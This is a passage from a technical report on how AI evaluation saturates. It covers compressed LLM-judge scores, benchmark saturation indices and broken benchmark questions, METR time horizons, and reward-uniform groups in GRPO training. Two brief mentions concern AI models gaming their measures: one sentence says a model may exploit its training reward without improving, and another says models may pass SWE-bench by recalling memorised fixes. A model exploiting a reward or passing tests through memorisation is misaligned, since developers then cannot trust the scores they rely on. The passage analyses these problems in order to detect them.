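Telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer removed much of the effect of the range. On the 500 mathematics problems, 64.8 percent of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range had differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100, and the instruction cut this share to 3.2 percent. On open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. The instruction makes scales more comparable by encouraging the judge to use the top mark, so it can't be expected to separate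 excellent answers from one another.

### How to test a judge for compression

Suppose a company wants a language model to grade replies to customers from 1 to 10. The company has 200 pairs of replies, and its experienced staff agree on which reply in each pair is better.

The company first draws a histogram of the 400 scores. Suppose 40 replies get a 10, 240 get a 9, 100 get an 8 and 20 get a 7. The judge is using only four of the ten marks, and 60 percent of its scores are 9s. This would be reasonable if the replies were almost equally good, but the staff found clear differences between them.

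Next it counts the ties within pairs. If 90 pairs tie, the tie rate is 45 percent. Two replies chosen at random from this histogram would tie about 44 percent of the time, so the judge gives different scores to paired replies no more often than to replies chosen at random.

The company then checks whether the judge ranks the replies in each pair correctly. Suppose the judge gives the better reply a higher score in 88 pairs and a lower score in 22. Strict agreement is 44 percent and lenient agreement is 89 percent. Breaking ties with a coin toss would pick the better reply 66.5 percent of the time. In the 110 pairs without a tie, the judge is right 80 percent of the time, which suggests that it can recognise quality and that reading its scores more finely may help. If it were right in only 55 of the 110, the company should look for another judge.

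Scoring each answer repeatedly shows whether the gap between two answers' average scores is larger than the noise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the difference between two averages of ten scores has a standard error of 0.27, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 64 scores per answer, the standard error falls to 0.11, and the same gap is unlikely to be chance. Judges often give the same answer different scores. Girrbach and colleagues had judges score each answer ten times. Even the steadiest judges gave an answer their most frequent score for it only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50 percent of the time.

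To estimate how many repetitions are enough, Son and colleagues compared the average of eight scores with the average of 64 scores. The two typically differed by less than half a point out of 10, which is precise enough to tell a 5 from an 8, but not a 9.1 from a 9.3.

In the last test, the company plants a flaw in a good reply, such as changing the refund deadline from 30 days to 90, and checks whether the score falls. It also makes a harmless change, such as replacing "purchase" with "order", to see how much the score moves when the quality stays the same. If the wrong deadline doesn't lower the score, the judge is missing an important error, and a scale with more steps won't help.

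Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that the larger GPT-OSS judge had scored above its average for the problem but that had done little to help a model solve related problems. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to check the argument, 77 contained incorrect reasoning, and some did both. Son and colleagues chose these solutions because the judge's scores disagreed with how much the solutions helped, so the figures show what kinds of errors the judge missed, but not how often it missed them. They also show that a judge that uses the whole scale can still score polished but incomplete arguments too highly.

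### Getting finer scores from the same judge

When a judge is about to write a score, it has a probability for every possible number, but the user normally sees only one. Girrbach and colleagues calculate the average of all the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities:

$$S = \sum_{n} n\,P(n)$$

Here *P*(*n*) is the probability that the next token is the score *n*. Suppose a judge has the following probabilities for two answers:

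| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.2 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 7.7 |

If the judge always writes the most likely score, both answers get an 8. If it draws one score for each answer at random, A scores higher 49.5 percent of the time, they tie 41 percent of the time, and B scores higher 9.5 percent of the time. The weighted average always puts A first. Averaging many random draws would approach the same values but take much more computation.

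Girrbach and colleagues also tried asking the judge whether an answer is good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. A third method uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method chose the preferred answer, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ties between written scores count as random guesses.

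| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The weighted average improved three judges by four to six percentage points but made the other two worse. Prometheus, which its developers trained specifically for grading, didn't follow the new prompt. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to poorly calibrated probabilities. Errors can also occur if a model writes 10 as two tokens, 1 and 0, because a program that reads only the first token will record the highest score as the lowest.

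Probes can work when the output probabilities don't, but they need training examples, and probe quality varied considerably between training runs. They also don't always improve accuracy. For Phi-4, a probe raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 59 to 88 percent but lowered it on UltraFeedback from 76 to 68 percent.

The benefit was sometimes larger when a judge had to rank many answers. Girrbach and colleagues had 22 models respond to 1,000 prompts and compared each judge's ranking with one by GPT-5-mini. The weighted average raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama, from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene and from 0.38 to 0.42 for Phi-4. But when they compared scores with ratings by people or GPT-4 on a five-point scale, weighting made almost no difference for these judges. This makes sense if weighting mainly separates answers that would otherwise tie.

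Another way to break ties is to add an independent measurement. Uehara combined the language model's fluency scores with a continuous measure based mainly on the timing of speech and pauses. The timing measure alone correlated with the human ratings at 0.764, and the combination reached 0.818. Most of the gain came from using timing to order speakers who had received the same score from the model.

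One limitation of the weighted average is that Girrbach and colleagues compute it before the judge has written any analysis. Many judges write a critique first, and the probabilities of the scores then depend on that critique. Using the probabilities after only one critique leaves out the variation between critiques, so a developer would still need to average over several.

A weighted average of the possible scores, read directly after the prompt, is the same every time, but it can still be wrong, and rewording the prompt may reveal this. Even a small error matters if the score becomes a reward in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which can magnify the error.

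## Benchmarks on which the leading models tie

Scores for whole models can bunch together, just as a judge's scores for single answers do. To measure how often this happens, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and other developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. From these reports and widely cited papers, they chose 60 text-based benchmarks with clear scoring rules and recent enough public results. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.

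### How the saturation index works

Let $s_1$ be the best score on a benchmark and $s_5$ the fifth best, both as fractions of full marks, and let *n* be the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores as

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

They divide the actual difference by this uncertainty and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

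$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{u}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An exact tie gives an index of 1, and the index falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. The gap is 0.01 and the uncertainty is 0.0338, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

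The table shows five of their cases. The last column recalculates the index with the usual standard error, which divides by *n* instead of its square root.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Uncertainty (points) | Index | Index with usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
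| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the usual formula would make the uncertainty on the largest ones tiny. For MATH-500, the square root makes the uncertainty 4.7 times as large, and without it the index drops from "very high" to "low". Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to the usual formula kept the order much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of five. Using the top three models instead of the top five kept 48 percent in the same category. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

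Neither formula is clearly right. The usual one makes scores look too precise because it ignores differences in prompts and software between the results on a public leaderboard. Both formulas also treat the models' results as independent, although the models answer the same questions. Comparing the models question by question can often detect smaller differences.

The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to full marks, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. The 29 benchmarks with a high index can include some that the models are far from solving. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its leaders tie at about 79 percent, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. Majumdar applied the index to different types of task and found that most writing benchmarks had a high index with best scores well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks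 with a high index all had nearly perfect scores. Majumdar attributes this to writing depending partly on taste, which no model can infer from the prompt, but noisy grading could produce the same pattern.

Scores can still rise on a benchmark with a high index. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Akhtar and colleagues list top scores from 82.9 to 87.7 percent, which give an index of about 0.80. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 94.1 percent by August 2026.

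*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) uses a simpler rule, calling a benchmark saturated if more than half of the models score above 80 percent. The paper tests 41 small models on recognising what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. On SNIPS, which has only seven possible answers, 32 of the 41 scored above 80 percent. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91 percent on SNIPS but averaged only 21 percent across all the tests. Another test, MASSIVE, isn't saturated under this rule because no model passed 80 percent, but the top five were statistically tied on the 500 examples used. A developer choosing among the best models would learn little from either test.

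### Which benchmarks saturate

In Akhtar and colleagues' joint analysis, a benchmark's age and size had the most consistent association with the index. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 43 percent were already saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant when age was considered alone.

Benchmarks with more questions had lower indices, partly because the formula lowers the index as the number of questions rises. If MATH-500 had 50,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.42 instead of 0.92. Larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but their lower indices don't show that models take longer to master them.

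Several common precautions against saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers, and benchmarks with varied wording were no less saturated than those with questions built from a template. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out an effect.

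Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. That has changed for ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, on which Agarwal and Jain report a best score of 92.5 percent in August 2026.

### How quickly the ceiling arrives

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5 percent of Tier 4 when the tier came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

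When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to Agarwal and Jain. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's working context. The 62.7 percent score is the one to compare with other models' scores, but the higher score suggests that the room left for improvement on the standard version is partly due to the software.

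### False ceilings caused by broken questions

Broken questions can stop scores from rising long before models reach the limit of their ability. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software faults and runs tests on each fix. OpenAI found that many of these tests reject working solutions, as Akhtar and colleagues note. It audited the 138 problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4 percent of them, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

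That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If a sound solution could not pass those tests, a model that fixed every fault correctly would score about 84 percent. A model could do better by remembering the original fix, including details that the task description leaves out but the tests require. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Above a certain point, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

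OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, so the audit was suited to finding tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient accept incorrect solutions, so they are more likely to belong to problems that models usually pass.

Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, addressing errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, down from 50, according to Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 5 percent from July 2025 and the later 97.6 percent are scores on different tests, but the correction can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to pass, a score of 5 percent would have meant solving about 9 percent of the rest.

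Labels can also be ambiguous without being plainly wrong. On MASSIVE, Ganesh and colleagues found that the most frequent error for 21 of the 41 models was labeling a request to play music as a question about music. When models from many developers make the same mistake, the categories are a likely cause. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, so researchers have had more time to find faults in them.

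### When a scale runs out of long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The scale has no maximum score, but its estimates are precise only where METR has enough tasks, including some that the model fails.

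Suppose a model's odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. A model with a horizon of 20 hours then completes an eight-hour task 71 percent of the time, and a model with a horizon of 200 hours completes it 96 percent of the time. If the longest tasks in the set are five eight-hour ones, the first model completes all five 19 percent of the time and the second 82 percent. Two models whose horizons differ tenfold can therefore both get a perfect result on these tasks.

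METR's published measurements became less precise in this way. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction but were wider for current models "as our benchmark begins to saturate". For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The range extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

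The limit applied to that set of tasks and didn't mean that models had stopped improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new METR results. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

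Models still had plenty of room to improve on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are harder to saturate, but their results depend more on who grades them.

### Harder questions and the broken record

The usual remedy is to replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain found that the developers of four leading models no longer reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500 but did report scores on newer tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

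The newer tests show differences between models that the old ones did not. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6 percent on MATH-500, which would have put it third in Akhtar and colleagues' top five. On MMLU-Pro it scored 81.7 percent, ten points below Claude Opus 5. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 11.2 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for Opus 5 with tools. Most of these figures come from the models' developers, and differences in set-up may explain part of the gaps.

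An old benchmark can still show whether a weaker model has reached a known standard. Ganesh and colleagues would keep SNIPS mainly for comparison with earlier results. But once the leading developers stop running a test, nobody can compare new models on it, and the harder test that replaces it has no results for many of the old ones.

METR ran into this problem when it enlarged its set of tasks. It re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and some, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software. METR also left out models that had been far behind the leaders when they were released, since they would hardly have affected the trend. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

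Long tasks are also expensive to time, since having three experts each complete a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work. METR already relies on estimates for tasks without reliable timings, and errors in those estimates shift the scale.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Hofmann and colleagues expect adaptive testing to delay saturation because their ability estimate, unlike plain accuracy, weights hard and easy questions differently. But each model answers a different set of questions, so comparisons depend on the estimated difficulties, which they treat as fixed when testing a new model. If a hard question has leaked into the new model's training data, a correct answer will raise its estimated ability too much.

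A developer can instead pick one informative subset of questions and give it to every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes a method that builds the subset by repeatedly adding the question that most reduces the total error in ability estimates for a group of existing models. Because the questions are the same for every model, some models will face more that are too easy or too hard for them. The method also discards questions on which the existing models' results hardly vary. This removes questions that all of them pass, but also questions that all of them fail, which may be needed to measure a stronger model.

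### Asking for more than a single success

Scoring repeated success (pass^*k*) helps only on tasks where results vary from one attempt to the next. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't publish a time horizon for 99 percent reliability. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A stricter reliability standard would require a task set with fewer faults.

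A scale without a pass mark avoids this difficulty. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. People spent about $2,500 on each one-percent gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated their horizons at between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

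The contest has no maximum score, but each further gain is harder to find and to distinguish from noise. The results also cover only one project, and METR considers its estimate of the cost of the human work, which it based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort, very uncertain.

### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Pooled indices are meant to keep models comparable over time as benchmarks saturate and are replaced. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Much as item response theory does for test questions, it estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and several models in between on both. The results of the models tested on both show how much harder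 the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on one scale. Once a benchmark saturates, it adds little information about the leading models, and their scores depend mainly on harder benchmarks.

Linking two benchmarks depends on having enough models with scores on both, and there are few if developers drop the old benchmark as soon as a new one appears. An index also can't separate the leading models if they tie on every benchmark in the pool. And a single number hides differences between skills, as when a model improves at mathematics but gets worse at following instructions.

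An index can measure the speed of progress only if each point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which isn't necessary for ranking models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index to compare the company's recent progress with its past progress. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in the estimated rates, but not the possibility that equal steps on the index represent unequal gains in ability.

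Critics also object to converting the index into the length of real tasks a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such projections greatly overestimate what models can do on real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks whose answers a program can check.

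This is a stronger objection to the projections than to the index as a ranking. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software tasks. A conversion that works for one kind of work can therefore fail badly for another while the order of the models stays the same.

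## How much of a training batch carries no signal

A set of training prompts can saturate within a single run because the model improves as it practises on them, whereas a benchmark usually takes months or years. Several research teams have counted how many groups in a GRPO run have the same reward for every answer, so that the model learns nothing from them about which answers are better.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

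He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, define the *Advantage Collapse Rate* (ACR) as the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have practically no spread:

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\sigma_j < \tau]$$

Here *N* is the number of groups, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group *j*, and *τ* is a threshold, typically one millionth. The bracketed term is 1 if $\sigma_j$ is below *τ* and 0 otherwise.

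Suppose a batch has eight groups of eight rollouts, as in batch B below. Every rollout passes in two of the groups and every rollout fails in another two, so the rate is 4/8, or 0.5.

| Batch | Passes in each group | Average reward | All-pass groups | All-fail groups | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8, 8, 7, 4, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
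| C | 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

All three batches have the same average reward, although every group in A is informative and none in C is. A developer therefore can't tell from a flat reward curve whether the model is still getting useful feedback.

The loss curve doesn't show how much of a batch carries no signal. In the usual form of GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero, so at the start of an update the reward part of the loss is zero whether the group's rewards are mixed or all the same. Only the gradient of that part differs, and a loss plot doesn't show it.

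### What the counts show

He and colleagues trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 mathematics problems, using groups of eight answers. On average over the run, 45 percent of groups collapsed for the smallest model and 28 percent for the largest. For a seventh model, trained to write code, 41 percent collapsed. That model could solve 77 percent of the test problems before training, so many of its collapsed groups probably contained only passing answers, but He and colleagues don't report how many did.

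These rates depend heavily on the training settings. In separate runs that varied one setting at a time, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters had rates above 70 percent over the first 100 steps, while the rate was 15 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 36 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. He et al. suggest that a model can have a high rate when its training problems are much too easy for it, because it keeps solving them.

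In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) counted all-pass and all-fail groups separately. They trained three Qwen3 base models on 40,306 mathematics problems, with 256 groups of eight rollouts per step. The table compares the percentage of groups of each kind for 5,000 prompts before training with the average over the first 200 steps of ordinary GRPO.

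| Model size | Mixed: before | Mixed: during | All-fail: before | All-fail: during | All-pass: before | All-pass: during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 25.7 | 33.8 | 74.2 | 61.5 | 0.02 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 36.7 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 47.4 | 0.02 | 8.6 |
| 4 billion | 50.5 | 48.8 | 49.5 | 30.1 | 0.00 | 21.1 |

For the largest model, the share of uniform groups hardly changed, from 49.5 percent before training to an average of 51.2 percent during it. But the all-fail share fell by 19 percentage points and the all-pass share rose by 21. All-pass groups were rare in the early steps, so their share was probably above the training average by the end. The model went through the training set only about 1.3 times in 200 steps, so this shift took little repetition of the same problems.

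A developer who logged only the total would have missed this change, which matters because all-fail and all-pass groups need different remedies. A model that fails every attempt at a problem may need easier problems or hints, or it may succeed later in training without help. An all-pass group calls for a harder problem, a finer grade, or a check on whether the grader is too lenient. Making the problems harder would be a mistake for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which had about 13 all-fail groups for every all-pass group.

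Collapse also occurs outside mathematics. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate phone apps from screenshots. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14 percent at the start of GRPO training to 48 percent at a later stage. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's actions becoming more predictable during training, which makes both all-pass and all-fail groups more common. The problem is greatest for actions such as pressing the back button, because the grader marks them almost entirely right or wrong, while a tap can earn partial credit for landing near the target.

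Their measure counts rollouts instead of groups, so it isn't directly comparable with the ACR. In a group with scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, the two middle rollouts have advantages of zero, but the model can still learn from the other two.

### Why early collapse predicts final accuracy

He and colleagues also tested whether collapse early in training predicts how a run will end. They trained models under 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They then compared the average ACR over the first 100 steps with final accuracy on MATH-500. The correlation was −0.785, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.617, meaning that a straight line through the points accounts for about 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. The line is

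$$\text{final accuracy} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}$$

It predicts that a run with an early rate of 0.5 will finish about nine percentage points below one with a rate of 0.2.

This doesn't show that collapse causes poor results, because model size, problem difficulty and group size all varied, and each can affect both the collapse rate and the MATH-500 score. A small model fails every attempt at many problems, which raises its collapse rate, and it scores poorly on MATH-500 because it is weak at mathematics. Very easy and very hard problems produce uniform groups, but they may also be worse teaching material for other reasons. Larger groups are less likely to be uniform, and they also give the model more rollouts to learn from for each problem.

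The six models in the main experiment show how much the starting level matters. Figures are percentages, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

| Model | ACR during GRPO | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45 | 6.8 | 24.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40 | 31.8 | 58.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35 | 63.0 | 68.9 | 5.9 |
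| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33 | 60.8 | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28 | 68.4 | 72.5 | 4.1 |

The 14-billion-parameter model had the least collapse and the highest final accuracy, but it was already at 68.4 percent before training. The two models with the most collapse improved the most. Collapse probably didn't help them, since weak models have more room to improve, and some of the early gain may come from learning to present answers in the required format. But because the pattern reverses when the models are compared by improvement, final accuracy is a poor measure of how much collapse slows learning.

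The runs that changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, come closer to a causal test. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the early collapse rate from 46 to 8 percent, but accuracy was highest at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5. He and colleagues conclude that a low rate is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. The temperature results support only the claim that it is not sufficient, and only weakly, because a high temperature also makes the answers worse. He and colleagues also ran a better test, changing the rewards of collapsed groups directly by adding artificial rewards to the calculation.

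A correlation can be useful for prediction without being causal. If one of several similar runs has 70 percent uniform groups after 100 steps, the developer has good reason to inspect that run before paying to finish it. But lowering the percentage won't necessarily improve the model.

### What to log, and what each measure misses

Ghosh and colleagues argue that several failures can't be told apart from a reward curve alone. The model may be exploiting the reward without improving on new problems, rewards within groups may have become uniform, answers may have lost their variety, or training may have become unstable. At every step, they therefore logged the spread of rewards within groups, the share of groups with no spread, the entropy of the model's choices and the size of the gradient.

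The all-pass share is the most direct sign of saturation, but it falls as groups get larger, so it can be compared only between runs with the same group size. It also doesn't measure how good the passing answers are.

The average spread of rewards within groups also gives information about the groups that are still mixed. With pass/fail rewards, a group's spread is largest when half its answers pass. With an LLM judge, a spread threshold of one millionth would count a group as carrying signal even if its scores differed only by chance. A developer could instead set the threshold near the amount that scores vary when the judge grades the same answer repeatedly.

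The *effective batch size* is the number of rollouts that belong to mixed groups. In Yoo and colleagues' runs, it averaged 692 of 2,048 for the smallest model, 902 for the middle one and 999 for the largest. The other rollouts, in uniform groups, took just as much compute to generate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the update took only 40 of the 194 seconds in a training step, so dropping the uniform groups from the update saves little time.

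A small effective batch also makes the update noisier, and two runs with the same number of steps may differ greatly in how much data contributed to training. But the effective batch size counts all mixed groups equally. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had one to three passes in 41 percent of groups and four to seven in 10 percent, so most of its useful groups were ones it usually failed. The effective batch size also counts a group as useful if its only failure is a grading mistake.

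Of these measures, only the score on held-out problems, which the model never trains on, tests whether learning carries over to new problems. In Ghosh and colleagues' runs with groups of four, held-out reward improved more slowly than training reward for two of the three models. But held-out tests take time, so teams run them less often. Ghosh and colleagues ran theirs every 100 steps and attribute the poor fit of some of their held-out curves to having too few points.

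The choice of held-out test also matters, because a team that tracks only one test can miss a decline on another. In the main experiment by He and colleagues, all six models improved on MATH-500 with GRPO but got worse on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. The 14-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 89.2 to 71.8 percent. He and colleagues gave the untrained models the better of two prompts, which may account for part of the drop.

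*Policy entropy* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it falls, the model's answers become more alike, which can give early warning of groups whose answers all get the same reward. But entropy measures variety in the text, not in the rewards. If a model phrases eight correct solutions in eight different ways, entropy stays high even though all eight get the same reward. High entropy can also come from careless answers, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a goal in itself.

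### Pass-rate limits for choosing prompts

One way to avoid uniform groups is to choose prompts that the model sometimes solves. He et al. sorted problems from the MATH training set into seven levels by how often Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them. They took their 500 problems from the level with success rates of 30 to 50 percent.

If those success rates had held during training, only about 1 to 6 percent of that model's groups of eight would have been uniform. Instead, 40 percent were (25 percent all-fail and 15 percent all-pass). The pass rates during training must therefore have spread well outside the chosen limits, so checking prompts once before training is not enough to keep groups mixed. The first estimates may have been noisy, the sampling conditions may have differed, or the model may have changed as it learned. He and colleagues also used the same 500 problems for all six models, although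 limits set with one model can be wrong for another.

Yoo and colleagues set no pass-rate limit in advance. They removed only prompts longer than 1,024 tokens, then dropped uniform groups as they appeared. DAPO, an openly published training recipe, also drops uniform groups as they appear. This approach adapts to the current model, but it can identify a uniform group only after the model has generated all eight answers.

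Developers also describe their choices in the technical reports they publish with their models. Ghosh and colleagues, who cite reports from MiniMax and Mistral, point out that the settings in such reports are tuned to one particular situation and don't by themselves predict what will happen in another. The same applies to pass-rate limits. If a team keeps only prompts with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9 and ends up with an excellent model, the limits may have helped, made no difference or removed useful problems. To find out, the team would have to train the same model again without the limits, on the same computing budget.

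## Experiments that drop or replace prompts the model already solves

A few teams have trained the same model with and without the prompts it already solves. Their results differ, partly because researchers use "filtering" for procedures that take different amounts of compute and have different effects.

### Four ways to spend less on solved prompts

Suppose a developer samples 16 answers to each of 48 prompts and then updates the model. The simplest procedure, *zero-variance filtering*, generates all 768 answers but leaves out of the loss the uniform groups, in which every answer got the same reward. The rewards in those groups give no gradient anyway, so filtering affects training only indirectly. If the loss is an average over all 48 prompts, each mixed group has a weight of 1/48. After filtering, each has a weight of 1/36 in a batch with 36 mixed groups and 1/12 in a batch with 12, so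 batches with little signal move the model more than they would without filtering. Filtering can also stop other terms in the loss, such as the KL penalty, from acting on the uniform groups.

*Dynamic sampling* comes from the training recipe DAPO (2025). The developer discards the uniform groups and samples answers to new prompts until the batch contains 48 mixed groups, so every update uses the same number of informative groups.

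*Retirement* permanently removes a prompt once the model's recorded pass rate on it reaches a limit, such as 0.9. The developer must still generate the answers that show the prompt is easy, but doesn't have to generate more in later epochs.

*Difficulty prediction* is meant to avoid wasted rollouts. The developer estimates each prompt's pass rate from earlier results or a small first sample, then gives easy prompts few or no further rollouts.

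| Procedure | When the developer identifies a solved prompt | Rollouts spent on it | What the procedure removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-variance filtering | After sampling a full group | A full group every time | All-pass and all-fail groups, for one update |
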